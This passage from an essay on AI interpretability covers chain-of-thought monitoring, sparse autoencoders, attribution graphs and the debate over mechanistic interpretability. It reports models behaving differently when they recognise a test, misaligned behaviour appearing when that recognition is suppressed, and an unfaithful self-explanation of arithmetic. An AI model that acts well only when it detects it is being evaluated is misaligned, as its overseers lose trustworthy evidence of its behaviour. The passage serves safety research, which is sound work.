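where H measures uncertainty. The reward is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. In three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it, the method made monitoring easier. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that nobody had degraded in this way. But predicting the output is not the same as knowing what caused it. A chain of thought that invents an argument for option B lets the reader predict the answer B perfectly, even if the real cause was a professor's opinion.

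Researchers with access to a model's internal activations have another source of evidence. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tried to detect reliance on hints both in models that reason in words and in models that reason in unreadable lists of numbers. Their success depended more on the task and on how much of the model's internals the monitor could see than on whether the model reasoned in words.

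### Features and attribution graphs

Recording when each artificial neuron becomes active usually fails to show how a language model works, because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. The common explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small additional network that takes a list of activations a, converts it into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and reconstructs the original from z:

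z = max(0, Wa + b), â = Dz + c.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once, much as CORELS penalises extra rules. This assumes each column of D has a fixed length, since otherwise training could shrink z and enlarge D to avoid the penalty. Each entry of z is called a feature. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have another AI system read them.

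Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music that expresses discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can turn a feature up or down. When they turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

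A list of features, like a list of relevant inputs, doesn't show how the model combines them. Anthropic's researchers addressed this with attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) developed the method on an 18-layer model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

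They first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate the parts of the model that process each word's information. They then swapped it in for those parts, which gives a "replacement model" that people can read more easily. For a particular prompt, they add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from the original, calculate how strongly each feature influences the others, and discard the weak influences. The remaining features, with arrows showing the influences between them, form the attribution graph.

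Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here, and Lindsey and colleagues accept that a graph gives only hypotheses about the original model. They test these by changing the original model's activations. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step about the state. Their method of changing activations guarantees some agreement with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

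The same method showed that the model gave a false account of how it did simple arithmetic. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

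Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. Its incorrect explanation therefore needn't have been an attempt to deceive, though it is the kind of plausible but misleading explanation that Lipton warned about. Because the model gave this explanation after its answer, the example doesn't show that a chain of thought written beforehand would be equally wrong.

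The researchers also tried medical questions. In one, they described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and signs of liver trouble, and asked what other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem that the model had also represented.

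For another patient, with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model recommended asking about chest pain. That is a sensible question, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses, and a doctor who needed to check its reasoning couldn't have told either.

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model's behaviour, because even in the successful cases they found only a small part of what the model was doing. The examples they published were ones that had worked. The prompts were also much shorter than the long documents and chains of thought that models now process and produce.

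### Whether safety depends on understanding the internals

Amodei describes a "race between interpretability and model intelligence" and argues that it would be basically unacceptable to remain ignorant of how very powerful systems work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei was prepared to bet on something like a medical scan for AI within five to ten years, but worried that powerful systems might arrive sooner.

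His main reason directly challenges the view that validation is enough. Developers test models' behavior for deception, but he considers this unreliable because a deceptive model would try to pass the test. He compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. This problem doesn't arise in London's comparison with drugs, because aspirin can't detect that it is in a clinical trial and act differently.

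When Amodei wrote, he acknowledged that nobody had solid evidence of such deception in realistic conditions. Later that year, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no harmful or deceptive behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. This at least shows how such tests could fail to detect bad behaviour.

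Anthropic's researchers reduced this effect by changing the model's activations. They compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction v associated with recognising a test. They then subtracted some of it while the model ran:

a′ = a − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Altering a model can cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it, and Google DeepMind's researchers say that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty. Still, the case supports Amodei's premise that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. More test questions of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem, although more realistic ones might have.

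In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue against Amodei's remedy, mechanistic interpretability. This is the attempt to work out which neurons and circuits produce a model's behaviour. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. A shorter explanation would probably leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

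The argument about size is strong against hopes of a complete explanation but weaker against partial explanations. For example, the pneumonia team learned of a real danger from the asthma rule, which was a single sentence.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor record. In one project, researchers took months to find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in a specific task, and those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Their reason for dismissing saliency maps is weaker than they suggest, because maps from plain gradients passed the test with randomised networks.

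Like London, they think people can make a system safer without knowing its mechanism. But they would examine its internals as well as its behaviour. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then measures or changes them. The change to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was of this kind, and it required access to the model's internals but very little understanding of how they worked.

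The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction during 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress largely by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from a few features. The team now considers this a mistake, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant in practice. The researchers learned more from trying specific tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but for the most part the classifiers did not.

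The team now starts from a concrete task, such as stopping a model from behaving differently in tests, and tries the simplest methods first, including reading the chain of thought. It turns to more complicated methods only if those fail. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for in 2017, since explanations are judged by whether they help someone do a real job. It also applies the validators' standard to interpretability, which requires evidence that a method works, however convincing its theory.

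Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has become more pessimistic about the original project. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that he considers the most ambitious version of it "probably dead". The team doesn't want all such work to stop. In his 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues for tying research to tasks that can show whether it is succeeding. He and Hendrycks had also both backed Korbak and colleagues' recommendation to monitor chains of thought.

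The remaining disagreement is mostly about problems that nobody has thought to test for. Google DeepMind's researchers still find sparse autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but think other methods work better once someone knows what to look for. One way to test whether interpretability helps find unknown problems is to plant one in a model. Amodei says one team at Anthropic did this, and several others investigated without knowing what the flaw was. More than one team found it, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This result is more encouraging than the experiment in which explanations failed to make people reject flawed dog-breed classifiers. But the teams knew that something was wrong and had time to investigate, and Amodei doesn't say whether they would have found the flaw without the tools.
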